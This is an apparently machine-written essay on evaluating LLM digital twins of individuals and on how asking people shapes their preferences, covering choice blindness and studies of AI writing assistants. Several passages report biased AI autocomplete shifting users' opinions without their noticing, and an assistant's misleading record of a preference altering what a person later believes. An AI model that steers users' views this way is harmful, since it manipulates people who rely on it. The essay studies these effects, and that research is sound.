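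The best objection is that people's judgments about standards can depend on the question too. The reactor ratings were judgments of harm, and the kidney choices were judgments of who ought to be treated first, rather than reports of what people wanted for themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues suspect that people would agree to different degrees with "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users", and that many endorse abstract principles they have never thought about. Asking the public in different ways could therefore produce different standards.

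Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can reply that a standard doesn't need to have existed in anyone's head beforehand. A town can agree on a speed limit after a public debate, and the limit can bind drivers even though another debate might have led to a different number. A standard reached this way has some authority if the debate was fair and people can reopen it. But the agreement covers only how the assistant should behave, and the woman still has to choose between her payments.

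## Testing digital twins against people whose answers vary

The woman with the settlement might hand the decision to a digital twin, which could answer for her immediately and as many times as anyone wanted. She would first want to know how well it matched her. Developers usually test this by comparing a twin's answers with the person's own, but the comparison is harder to interpret when the person might answer differently the next time.

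### How developers score a twin

Developers test a twin on questions whose answers they have kept out of its prompt, and they ask the person those questions a second time, usually about two weeks later. Test-retest accuracy is how closely her second answers match her first. Developers then report

normalised accuracy = twin's accuracy / person's test-retest accuracy

Park and colleagues first published their results in 2024, as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. They asked their 1,052 participants and the twins 177 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers people's circumstances as well as their opinions. Twins built from the interviews gave the same answer as their humans 68.85% of the time, so they differed on almost a third of the questions. The humans matched their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalised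 accuracy of about 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), which proposes a way to study AI copies of people's personalities, stresses that this 85% is not the rate at which twins and people agree.

Toubia and his co-authors gave each twin in Twin-2K-500 its human's answers to questions about personality, ability, finances and background. They then tested the twins on 17 other tasks, most of them classic experiments on biases in judgment and choice. A yes-or-no answer scored 1 for a match and 0 for a miss. An answer on a scale lost credit in proportion to its distance from the human's, so on a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answered 6 when its human had answered 5 scored 0.83. The twins averaged 71.72% and the humans' second answers averaged 81.72%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalised accuracy of about 88%.

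### What dividing by the retest hides

Dividing a twin's accuracy by the person's test-retest accuracy is meant to avoid penalising the twin for missing answers that the person wouldn't repeat. It can also give a perfect score to a twin of someone who has no view to represent. Suppose someone answers a yes-or-no question by flipping a coin. Her second answer matches her first half the time, and a twin that answers at random also matches her half the time. The twin's normalised accuracy is then 0.5/0.5, or 100%.

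Normalised accuracy can go above 100%. If she says yes at random 70% of the time, her two answers agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A twin that always says yes is right 70% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 70/58, or about 121%. Her rate of agreement with herself is a poor upper limit on the twin's accuracy because her second answer is as noisy as her first.

A twin's normalised score can therefore rise without the twin learning anything about the person, as long as some of the questions get near-random answers. Suppose people have settled answers to half of a questionnaire's yes-or-no questions and answer the rest at random. Test-retest accuracy is then 75%. A twin that gets 80% of the settled answers right and guesses the others scores 65%, or 87% after dividing by the test-retest accuracy. A twin that guesses every answer scores 50%, or 67% after normalising.

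Real benchmarks have the same problem. In Twin-2K-500, random answers score 59.17%, partly because answers on a scale earn credit for being close. That is a normalised accuracy of 72% (59.17% divided by 81.72%), so the twins' 88% is much less impressive than it would be if random answers scored zero.

A better comparison starts from what a predictor could achieve without knowing the person. The latest version of the study by Park and colleagues uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and reports a test-retest accuracy of 79.5%. The last column here gives the share of the distance between the most common answer and the retest that each twin covers:

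| What the prediction draws on | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| The person's demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| The interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| The interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |

The interviews clearly help, since they cover half the distance and demographics cover almost none. But a normalised accuracy of 92% sounds like a nearly perfect copy, while 67% sounds like a useful but incomplete one. Even the 67% is only a rough guide because the retest isn't a true ceiling.

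The subject of the questions also matters. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews state the answer to about one survey question in ten and give a basis for inferring another four in ten. For example, the model can infer that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Whether someone has a supervisor is a fact she doesn't construct when a researcher asks. A twin can do well on such questions and still predict poorly how its human would trade money against delay.

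### Twins compared with a model that knows nothing about the person

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested twins on less familiar ground. They invited people from Twin-2K-500 to take part in 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and sharing misinformation. They then gave the same studies to the twins, and to versions of the same language model with less information or none. Across 164 outcomes, the averages were:

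| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| The person's answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, only random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

A model given no information about the person achieved about 88% of the twins' advantage over random answers. Adding hundreds of the person's answers to the demographic facts raised accuracy by 0.002, which chance could explain. Switching to other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, didn't help much.

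The correlations improved more than the accuracy did, because a correlation can rise when twins put people in the right order, even if their answers are no closer to the real ones. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate how little control they feel they have over their lives. One answers 2 out of 7 and the other 4. If twins built from demographics answer 3 for both, each is off by one point and the two people look the same. If full twins answer 3 and 5, each is still off by one point, but the order is right. A twin can therefore be useful for finding out who feels more in control without being any better at predicting a particular person's answer.

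A correlation can also run across one person's questions instead of across people, which usually makes twins look much better. Suppose Ana and Ben rate three statements from 1 to 7, and a model gives the same answers for both of them:

| Statement | Ana | Ben | Both twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents should feed their children | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Our town needs a new library | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Shops should be free to sell spoiled food | 1 | 2 | 1 |

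Across the three statements, the twin's answers correlate at 0.98 with Ana's and 0.96 with Ben's. But the twin's answers contain no information about how Ana differs from Ben. The correlations are high because almost everyone wants children fed and few people want to buy spoiled food.

Peng and colleagues point out that the much higher correlations in the 2024 interview study were calculated across each person's questions, while their own 0.197 was calculated across people. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, rebuilt the Twin-2K-500 twins with several other language models, including some from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and calculated both kinds of correlation from the same twins. Correlations across a person's questions were medium to large, but correlations across people were mostly below 0.30 and, for about half of the tasks, no higher than random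 answers might produce.

Unstable human answers limit how well any twin can score on this measure. If people's answers to a question correlate at 0.5 with their own answers two weeks later, even a twin that captured everything lasting about them would reach only about 0.71, the square root of 0.5. But for noise alone to limit a perfect twin to 0.2, people's two answers would have to correlate at only about 0.04, leaving almost nothing to predict.

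Part of the trouble is that the 500 answers contain little information about the new questions. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on the same material and on up to 650 people's answers to the question it had to predict, but its average correlation stayed below 0.29. More data of the same kind about each person may therefore not help much.

The newest interview twins are better at telling people apart. In the latest results from Park and colleagues, twins built from interviews and surveys agreed with their own humans 73% of the time and with a model that knew nothing about those people 64% of the time. Twins built from demographics agreed with their humans 61% of the time and with the model 75% of the time. This is progress on the problem that Peng and colleagues found, though the General Social Survey, which Park and colleagues used, is closer to what the twins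 had been told than Peng and colleagues' 19 new studies were.

An average error can also hide which people the twin gets wrong. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four older or smaller models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had them fill in a 60-question personality test as each person. On openness to experience, scored from 1 to 5, GPT-4 was off by 0.50 on average, compared with 0.68 for random draws from the scores of a large reference population. But two of the other models were off by only 0.47 without reading any posts.

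GPT-4's error on openness was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of people and 1.1 for the least open quarter. Most people in the sample scored high, so a model that predicted high openness for everyone would be right about most of them. Unusual people have the most to gain from a digital twin, because guesses based on the average person fit them poorly, but these twins were least accurate for many of them.

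### Right on average and wrong about individuals

Researchers who only need an average could still use twins to replace some participants in an experiment. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, set a test for this called statistical substitutability. Twins pass if adding their predictions to a smaller human sample introduces no bias and gives an estimate at least as precise as the full sample would.

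The method starts by comparing people's answers with their twins' answers to measure the twins' average error. The researcher corrects for this error and adds predictions from the twins of people she hasn't asked. The correction removes the bias, but the extra predictions make the estimate more precise only if the twins' answers help predict who will answer above or below the average.

Let ρ be the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers among people who saw the same version of the question. An unlimited supply of twins can reduce the variance of the estimate by a fraction of at most roughly ρ². If ρ is 0.2, that is a 4% reduction, about the same as recruiting 4% more people. To make up for a sample that is 10% too small, the researcher needs ρ² above 0.1, or ρ above about 0.32.

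Wang and colleagues calculated ρ for 12 experiments in Twin-2K-500. The median was 0.028 and the highest was 0.26, so the twins couldn't make up a 10% shortfall in any of the experiments. Three of the results show how little the average effect reveals about individuals. The effects are in standard deviations:

| Experiment | Effect on people | Effect on twins | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing (the disease problem) | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.003 |
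| Myside bias | 0.344 | 0.175 | 0.170 |
| Proportion dominance | 0.224 | −0.040 | 0.260 |

In the disease problem, the twins responded to the change from lives saved to lives lost slightly more strongly than people did. But among people who had read the same version, a twin's answer barely helped predict whether its human was more or less willing to gamble than the others. Randomly swapping the twins among those people would have left the average effect unchanged. In the experiment on proportion dominance, the tendency to respond to proportions more than to absolute numbers, the twins were better at predicting how people differed from one another but got the direction of the effect wrong.

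The framing result has two possible explanations. The twins may have failed to capture lasting differences in how people feel about risk, or the answers of people who read the same version may have differed mostly by chance, leaving little for a twin to predict. Researchers could tell these apart by checking how well people's first answers to the disease problem predict their second.

The twins in these 12 experiments ran on GPT-4.1-mini, now an old model. Wang and colleagues also tested six models, some of them newer, on an easier task where a person's political party was directly relevant. GPT-5.4 had the highest average correlation, 0.222, and richer descriptions of each person didn't reliably help. Newer models came closer to people's average answers but didn't always get better at distinguishing between individuals.

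### A retest in the same words

All of these scores use a person's own consistency as the standard, and how consistent she appears depends on how researchers repeat the question. In Twin-2K-500, people returned after about two weeks and repeated each experiment in the same condition, so someone who had first read about lives saved read about lives saved again. Toubia and his co-authors did this to measure test-retest accuracy cleanly, and it was the right choice for measuring random error.

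A retest with the same wording can't separate a settled preference from an answer that depends on the wording. In DeKay's experiment, 23.8% of people took the gamble in the gain version and 47.5% took it in the loss version. If nobody would gamble in the gain version but take the sure option in the loss version, then 23.8% of people would gamble in both, 52.5% would take the sure option in both, and 23.7% would gamble only in the loss version. If people also never made mistakes, their answers would agree 100% of the time on a retest in the same version and 76.3% of the time on a retest in the other version.

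A twin that matched everyone's answers in the first test would get a perfect score, and the same-version retest would seem to confirm that it had captured lasting preferences. But for almost a quarter of people, it would have captured the effect of the wording. That effect recurs when people are asked the same question again, so the retest can't distinguish it from a lasting preference.

Correcting for unreliability doesn't solve this. Park and colleagues use a standard formula to estimate how well their twins would match people's personality scores if neither set of scores contained random error. The formula treats whatever changes between two sessions as error and whatever repeats as real. If both sessions use the same questions, the real part includes any effect those questions have each time.

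Twin-2K-500 also can't show how one person's answers change with the wording. In 11 of its experiments, each person saw the same version both times. The data can show that people who read about lives lost were more willing to gamble than people who read about lives saved, but not which people would have chosen differently had they read the other version.

This would have been easy to fix. When the 2,058 people returned for the last session, the researchers could have kept half of them in the same condition and moved the other half to a different one. Changes in the first half's answers would still have measured random error. Any additional change in the second half's answers would have shown how much the wording mattered, though a few people might have remembered the original version.

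### Three things a twin could match

A twin could aim to match the person's answer to one question, how her answers change across versions of the question, or whatever stays the same in all of them. The twin of the woman with the settlement would have to do something different for each aim.

If the aim is to match her answer to the assistant's first question, the twin should choose the $1,600. To test this, a developer needs her answer to that question and her answer when asked again on another day, to find out how often she slips. Almost all current benchmarks test twins this way.

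If the aim is to match her pattern of answers, the twin should choose the $1,600 but put the higher price on the $2,500. The developer needs to ask her both kinds of question several times, far enough apart that she doesn't just remember her answers. With only one answer of each kind, the developer might mistake random slips for framing effects.

Suppose people repeat their earlier answers 85% of the time when the wording stays the same and 70% when it changes. Random error then accounts for 15 percentage points of disagreement, and the change of wording adds another 15. A good twin would have to predict which people's answers change with the wording and in which direction. Matching the average framing effect wouldn't be enough, since the twins in the disease problem did that but couldn't distinguish one person from another.

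If the twin is meant to match only the preferences she expresses however she is asked, it should decline to rank the two payments. It could still rank either of them above $1,000 in five years, if she would do so however she was asked. This corresponds to Bernheim and Rangel's unambiguous choice relation. The developer needs answers in as many frames as possible, and the twin needs a way to indicate that its human has no settled preference.

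Scoring this last kind of twin takes two numbers. Suppose a woman has a settled ranking for 66 of 100 pairs of options, and her twin claims a ranking for 80 pairs, of which 60 are correct. The twin is right about 75% of the rankings it claims (60/80) and finds 91% of her settled rankings (60/66). Either number alone would be easy to raise. A twin that claimed only one obvious ranking could be right 100% of the time, and one that ranked every pair might find nearly all of her settled rankings while inventing rankings for the 34 pairs where she has none.

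| What the twin should match | Answers needed from the person | Correct prediction for the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Her answer to one question | The same question, twice | $1,600, if the question is a choice |
| Her pattern of answers | Several versions, each more than once | $1,600 when choosing, but a higher price for the $2,500 |
| What survives every version | As many versions as possible, each more than once | No settled ranking of the two payments |

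A developer can't try every frame, so the last test can only show that a preference has stayed the same across the frames tried so far. The developer should also compare the person's usual answers in each frame, so that a random slip doesn't count as a contradiction.

Researchers can ask a twin the same question in a thousand ways without tiring anyone, and the twin can start each time with no memory of the last question. But its response to a change in wording may come from the language model instead of the person. The Twin-2K-500 twins that ran on GPT-4.1-mini showed a strong framing effect in the disease problem. When Zhang and Ma used DeepSeek's models to build twins of people in the same dataset, those twins showed no framing effect and were equally cautious in both versions.

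Famous experiments make it harder to check whether a twin responds to framing as its human does, because language models have probably read about them. Peng and colleagues found that twins strongly followed the default in a well-known experiment but not in a new one. A twin that reproduces the textbook result could pass a test of framing without having learned anything about its human. Developers would need new questions and evidence of how each version changes real people's answers.

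### Twins that are more rational than their humans

Twins often avoid mistakes that people make. In one Twin-2K-500 task, people guessed the number of African countries in the United Nations after seeing a high or low number. Their guesses moved towards that number, while 98.8% of the twins gave the correct answer, 54. In a task that involved predicting a series of random events, all the twins used the best strategy, but only about 30% of people did.

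All the twins chose the safer option with the smaller prize, whichever version of Allais's problem they received. Savage reached these answers only after he noticed that his first ones conflicted. The humans were split, and their choices differed between versions as Allais had predicted.

Peng and colleagues call this hyper-rationality and found more of it in their new studies. For example, twins knew more than their humans about fees and surcharges. They also failed to reproduce two well-known effects in which adding an option to a menu changes which of the original options people prefer. Park and colleagues found that interviews and survey answers roughly halved most of the distortions they measured but didn't reduce hyper-rationality in games played for money.

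In those games, the rational choice was the one that would earn the player the most. A twin that chose it for a generous person would misrepresent her, because she may have shared the money on purpose. None of the prompted twins predicted people's choices better than using the average choice for each game.

A choice about a vaccine is harder to judge. The researchers described a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it, and a vaccine that prevents it but kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, both in the first test and in the retest, but only 4% of the twins did. Zhang and Ma found refusal rates between 0.2% and 9.4% with other models.

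Psychologists usually treat refusal as a bias in favour of doing nothing, but some of the people who refused may have thought dying from something they had chosen to take was worse than dying from the flu, or may have doubted that they would catch the flu at all. A twin that accepts the vaccine for them chooses consistently, but by a standard they might not share. Someone who refused because she had misread the two percentages would probably be glad of the correction.

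Being more consistent than people are is therefore always a fault in a twin meant to forecast what they will do, but not always in one meant to help them. Someone who asks her assistant how many African countries are in the United Nations wants the right number, not an imitation of her guess. Helping her is harder when no fact can settle which of her answers is the mistake, as with the holiday she would pay for with her settlement. A twin that always chose the $2,500 would have made up a ranking for her.

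### Reversals that belong to the model

Twins can also be less consistent than their humans, because language models reverse preferences even when they aren't asked to imitate a person. One experimenter tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 28 pairs of bets much like those in the Las Vegas casino. Each of the 25,920 calls was separate, so a model pricing a bet had no access to any choice it had made between that bet and another.

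In the main version of the experiment, the models' choices and prices conflicted 48.4% of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and still conflicted 30.7% of the time at the highest. In most of these conflicts, the model chose the P-bet but put a higher price on the $-bet, the same pattern seen in people. Conflicts were rare in pairs where one bet was plainly better than the other.

Some of this is noise, since the models didn't always give the same answer to the same question. But suppose a model chooses the P-bet in 80% of calls and gives it the higher price in only 35%. However its choices and prices are paired, at least 45% of the pairs must conflict. Calculated this way, the minimum conflict averaged 34.2% at the lowest reasoning settings and 27.1% at the highest.

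The models may give more weight to prizes when they name a price, as people seem to do, or they may have learned the pattern from descriptions of the human experiments. Either way, a developer who sees a twin reverse its preferences can't assume that it has captured a reversal in the person it imitates, because the two reversals could have separate causes and match only by coincidence.

To find out, the developer could test twins of people who never reverse. If these twins reverse as often as the twins of people who do reverse, the reversals come from the model. This again requires each person to choose and to set prices, tasks the usual benchmarks don't include.

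The same behaviour can therefore be faithful in one twin and unfaithful in another, and the verdict also depends on what the twin is for:

| The woman's answers | Her twin's answers | As a forecast | As a guide to acting for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour one payment throughout | Favour the same payment throughout | Right | Right |
| Favour one payment throughout | Conflict | Wrong | Wrong, because it loses a preference she has |
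| Conflict | Conflict in the same way | Right | Incomplete, because the result depends on who asks and how |
| Conflict | Favour one payment throughout | Wrong | Misleading, because it supplies a ranking she lacks |

### Twins for research and twins that act for someone

What a twin has to match depends on how the researcher will use the results. A shop that always displays two products side by side may only need to know what customers choose when they see both. A health ministry that hasn't yet decided how to word a leaflet needs to know how answers change with the wording. Either could accept twins that are wrong about individuals if the average is right, but would need human answers to check both the average and the size of any effect. In five experiments that Park and colleagues repeated, even the twins with the richest information exaggerated the differences between conditions by a median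 factor of about five.

Peng and colleagues mention another use, in which twins negotiate, work or date on a person's behalf. Errors about different people may cancel out in an average, but that doesn't help someone whose twin accepts the wrong job. *Identity from the Outside* describes the interview study as the strongest evidence so far that a model can match a particular person, but notes that the study tests only recorded answers to questionnaires and tasks. It doesn't test whether the twin could pass for the person in conversation, convince people who know her well or keep matching her over time.

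A twin that negotiates also has to answer other people's questions. Suppose a finance company wants to buy the woman's claim to the $2,500 and her twin reproduces all of her framing effects. The company could try hundreds of wordings on a copy of the twin until it found one that made the twin accept a low offer. The more exactly the twin copied her, the more useful it would be to the company for this practice. She might have fallen for the same wording, but nobody could have tried hundreds of them on her without her noticing.

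If the twin gave one fixed answer instead, it would be harder to exploit, but its developers would have chosen the answer for her, perhaps without knowing it. Peng and colleagues suggest that twins may be more promising as well-informed advisers than as exact copies. An adviser can tell her the rate of return on waiting without acting as if she had already decided.

A twin with authority to act could follow the preferences that stay the same however she is asked, and return the other decisions to her. For the settlement, it would have to report that she has no stable ranking of the two payments. None of the main benchmarks gives credit for that report, because they score a twin only on how closely its answers match hers.

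## How being asked changes what people later prefer

Anyone who checks a preference by asking about it twice assumes that the first question did not change the person. Suppose the woman's assistant asks her to choose between her two payments, and she picks the $1,600. When it asks again a month later, she gives the same answer. She may have preferred the $1,600 all along, she may remember her first answer and want to be consistent, or picking it may have made her like it more. The assistant would record a stable preference in all three cases.

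### Reasons for a choice one did not make

Striking evidence comes from experiments that gave people a false record of their own choices. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment in which 120 people looked at 15 pairs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for a reason. Three times per person, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead.

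People noticed only 13% of the 354 swapped faces at the time, and no more than 26% counting what they reported afterwards. They explained the swapped choices with as much detail and confidence as their real ones. Some gave reasons that fitted only the face they had rejected, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. This was the first report of choice blindness, which the annotators in *Aligning to Illusions* later showed with chatbot replies.

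The effect also appears with moral opinions, which most people care about more than which of two strangers is prettier. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with moral statements. A hidden slip of paper then reversed two of the statements, so someone who had agreed that governments should not monitor email on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that they should. When the experimenter went over the answers, 69% of people accepted at least one reversed opinion as their own. People missed about a third of the reversals even on statements they had rated at either end of the scale.

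To find out whether an unnoticed swap has changed someone's preference, researchers have to ask again. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, did so shortly before Sweden's 2010 election. They altered 113 voters' answers about policy so that each voter seemed to favour the opposing coalition, and then discussed the answers with them. On a 100-point scale, voting intentions moved an average of 15.9 points towards the altered answers. The intentions of 47 voters whose answers weren't altered moved 1.7 points.

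The study's headline figure is that 48% of voters were willing to consider changing sides. This includes 12% who were undecided both before and after, about 10% who switched coalitions, and 19% who went from decided to undecided. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found no change in voting intentions in Argentina.

### How long a false record lasts

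The Swedish voters restated their intentions within the same session, so their new views may not have lasted beyond it. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants, that followed people for longer. Each person rated 12 political proposals on a tablet and then went over four of the answers with an experimenter. The tablet had moved two of the four to the opposite side of the scale. People corrected about half of the altered answers. They rated the same proposals on paper a few minutes later, and again after about a week.

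The table gives the average shift towards the altered answer, in points out of 100, for the first and second experiments:

| Comparison | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| All altered answers, compared with unaltered ones | 13 and 12 | 5 and 7 |
| Altered answers that people accepted, compared with those they corrected | 22 and 21 | 13 and 14 |

The larger figures are harder to interpret because people chose which answers to correct, and they tended to accept alterations to answers they had been less confident about. The tablet picked at random which answers to alter, so the upper row is a better estimate of how a false record affects an average answer. By that measure, about half of the shift had faded within a week.

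Strandberg and colleagues asked some participants only to read out their answers and others to give reasons as well. Among people who accepted an altered answer, giving reasons added about 10 points to the shift measured a few minutes later. Giving reasons for an unaltered answer didn't shift it.

An assistant could easily create a misleading record without trickery. Suppose it records the woman's higher price for the $2,500 as "prefers to wait". Weeks later, it tells her she prefers to wait and asks why. She may give good reasons and believe them, even though she would have taken the $1,600 if the assistant had first asked her to choose.

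Some of the lasting shift may come from false memories. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, people who had accepted swapped answers later misremembered 68% of them in the direction of the swap. Someone who wants to be consistent might then repeat what she thinks she said before, whether or not she now feels differently about the issue.

Strandberg and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which false feedback affected later choices, making people more likely to pick an option they had supposedly picked before. With faces, though, the effect on liking seems to be short. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, asked people to rate each face after they had finished choosing, and again about 16 days later. The figures show how much more attractive the 25 people who did both ratings found the face they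 had originally chosen than the one they had rejected, in standard deviations of their own ratings:

| What happened after the choice | Same day | About 16 days later |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| They explained their real choice | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| They explained the swapped choice | 0.38 | 0.55 |

On the same day, explaining a real choice strengthened the preference and explaining a swapped one weakened it. Two weeks later the three figures were almost equal, though with so few participants the study could have missed a small lasting effect. Changes to political opinions may last longer because people can connect those opinions to their other beliefs, but the two studies also had different follow-up times.

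### Whether people notice and stay silent

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspect that many participants who seem not to notice that their choice was swapped do notice but say nothing. They swapped eight choices for each of 64 people and used a camera to measure the participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Pupils widened at the swapped pictures even when people didn't object. Several participants later said they thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the swaps were part of the experiment.

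After the session, Grassi and colleagues asked everyone to pick out the swapped pairs. People who had chosen between colour photographs identified 83% of the swaps they hadn't mentioned. People who had chosen between black-and-white faces, as in many earlier studies, identified only 29%. The combined figure of about 65% depends heavily on the kind of picture. Some people may not have noticed a swap at the time but worked it out afterwards.

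Hall, Johansson and Strandberg had tried to answer this objection in their study of moral opinions. Their participants could correct an answer without accusing anyone, by saying they had misread the question, and many seemed truly surprised when they learned about the trick. That is a fair reply for a paper survey, but it doesn't explain the widened pupils in a computer experiment. Trust also seems to matter. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (2025), people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed incompetent.

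If people notice that the record is wrong but say nothing, later changes in their preferences are harder to explain as simple deception, since they have less reason to follow a record they know is false. Grassi and colleagues suggest that people who barely cared which option they picked may change their minds when they see the other one, and that fading memories explain the rest of the effect. A person can reasonably change her mind in this way, but an agent would still need to know that she did so after seeing a false record, and it won't find out if she stays silent.

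### Liking what one has chosen

Psychologists have long believed that ordinary choices, which involve no false record, also change preferences. The usual test, which dates from the 1950s, is the free-choice design. People rate a set of items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's rating falls. The standard explanation was that people feel uncomfortable about giving up something good and reduce the discomfort by liking it less.

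In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen proved that this pattern can appear even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose a man's liking for a holiday in Greece is always 6 out of 10, and for one in Norway always 4. His ratings vary slightly, and the first time he happens to give both a 5. Because the ratings are equal, the researcher asks him to choose between the two, and he takes Greece, which he likes more. When he rates them again, he is as likely to rate each too high as too low, so on average he gives Greece a 6 and Norway a 4. Greece seems to have gained a point and Norway to have lost one, as though choosing had changed his preferences.

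The proof needs only two main assumptions, that ratings are imperfect measures of what people like and that choices depend at least partly on what people like. The choice is then evidence of a preference that the first rating missed. Averaging over more people doesn't remove the error, because it is in the same direction for all of them.

One remedy is to have a second group rate the items twice before choosing. Their choice can't have affected either rating, so any apparent change in this group is the artefact. Researchers can subtract it from the change in the group that chose between ratings. A 2021 meta-analysis by Hadar Enisman and colleagues covered 43 studies that avoided the artefact. Choosing still changed preferences by about 0.4 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect.

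Another remedy is to ensure that the choice can't reflect a preference. The review *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* describes experiments in which children chose between objects they couldn't see. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* recounts a version by Tali Sharot, Cristina Velasquez and Raymond Dolan, who led adults to believe that they were choosing between options flashed too quickly to see, when in fact there was nothing to choose between. People's ratings of the supposedly chosen option later rose if they thought they had chosen it themselves, but not if they thought a computer had.

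Like the false records, this suggests that people infer what they like partly from what they believe they have done. The effect may also last. Sharot and other colleagues reported in 2012 that choosing between similar holiday destinations still affected people's ratings of them more than two years later. The effect on faces in Taya's experiment was much shorter, and the evidence on duration remains mixed.

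Making a choice doesn't override everything else that affects a later answer. The casino players in Las Vegas chose between the bets before they priced them, so any extra liking for the P-bets they had chosen should have raised the prices they gave those bets. In the favourable pairs, they still usually put the higher price on the $-bet. The woman's assistant can't rely on a first choice to make her later prices consistent with it.

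### Questions that change what people do

Asking people what they expect to do can change what they do, which psychologists call the question-behaviour effect. In 1980 Steven Sherman asked people to predict whether they would spend three hours collecting money for a cancer charity if someone asked them to. Almost half said yes. A few days later, a different caller asked for their help, and 31% of the people who had made a prediction agreed, compared with 4% of those who hadn't.

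Most later effects are far smaller. Anthony Greenwald and colleagues reported in 1987 that asking people whether they would vote raised turnout sharply, but a much larger experiment by Jennifer Smith, Alan Gerber and Anton Orlich in 2003 found no clear effect. Three meta-analyses give these averages, in standard deviations:

| Meta-analysis | Behaviour covered | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chantelle Wood and colleagues (2016) | Many kinds | 0.24 |
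| Sarah Wilding and colleagues (2016) | Many kinds | 0.14 |
| Angela Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) | Health | 0.09 |

If half of the people in a study would act without being asked, an effect of 0.14 would raise the share to about 56%, and an effect of 0.09 to about 54%. These figures may be too high, because Rodrigues and colleagues found signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished, and Wilding and colleagues found smaller effects in more carefully controlled studies.

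A change in conduct is also weak evidence of a change in preference. Someone who tells a researcher that she would help a charity may later do so because she feels bound by her prediction, even if she wants to help no more than before. An agent that treats her help as independent confirmation of her answer would be counting the same answer twice.

### Writing and talking with AI

Several recent experiments have tested whether AI systems shift people's views while helping them express those views. In an early one, published by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues in 2023, more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an AI assistant set up to suggest text for one side. The people who used the assistant moved towards its side, both in their writing and in a survey afterwards. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023),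 most participants didn't notice that the assistant was biased, and the effect appeared again with a different topic. The researchers did not yet know how long the effect lasted.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, extended this work with two experiments. In them, 2,582 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty with an assistant that suggested biased completions, and their views again moved towards the assistant's position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, even for people who did not accept the suggested text. That is an eighth of the scale, about as much as a false record moved the average political answer within minutes. Warning people about the bias did not reliably protect them.

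In these experiments, the assistant's suggestions contain arguments that could persuade anyone who reads them, but the task also has people write as though those arguments were their own, which could shift their views too. To separate the two causes, the researchers showed some participants similar suggestions as plain text. The interactive assistant shifted views more than the text did, so writing with it had an effect beyond that of reading the arguments, perhaps for the same reason that explaining a swapped answer shifts views.

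People also let AI state their opinions without checking the result closely. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political proposals, and an AI model turned each view into a paragraph. When the researchers asked them to edit the paragraph until it reflected their opinion, they changed it only 23% of the time, usually slightly. Many of the paragraphs may have been accurate, and accepting a paragraph is different from adopting its view. But if an assistant later treats the paragraph as a record of what the person thinks, any error in it could have the same effect as a swapped answer.

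Conversation poses the same problem of separating content from asking. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people discussed an issue with one of three chatbots:

| Chatbot | People whose opinion changed |
|---|---|
| Always disagreed with them | 16 of 27 (59%) |
| Always agreed with them | 9 of 27 (33%) |
| Gave a balanced view | 9 of 29 (31%) |

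The difference between the disagreeing and balanced chatbots is probably due to what they said. The remaining 31% may reflect the act of discussing the issue, but also the arguments the balanced chatbot supplied and the fact that some people would have given a different answer the second time without any conversation. A comparison group that talked about something else would have helped to separate these causes.

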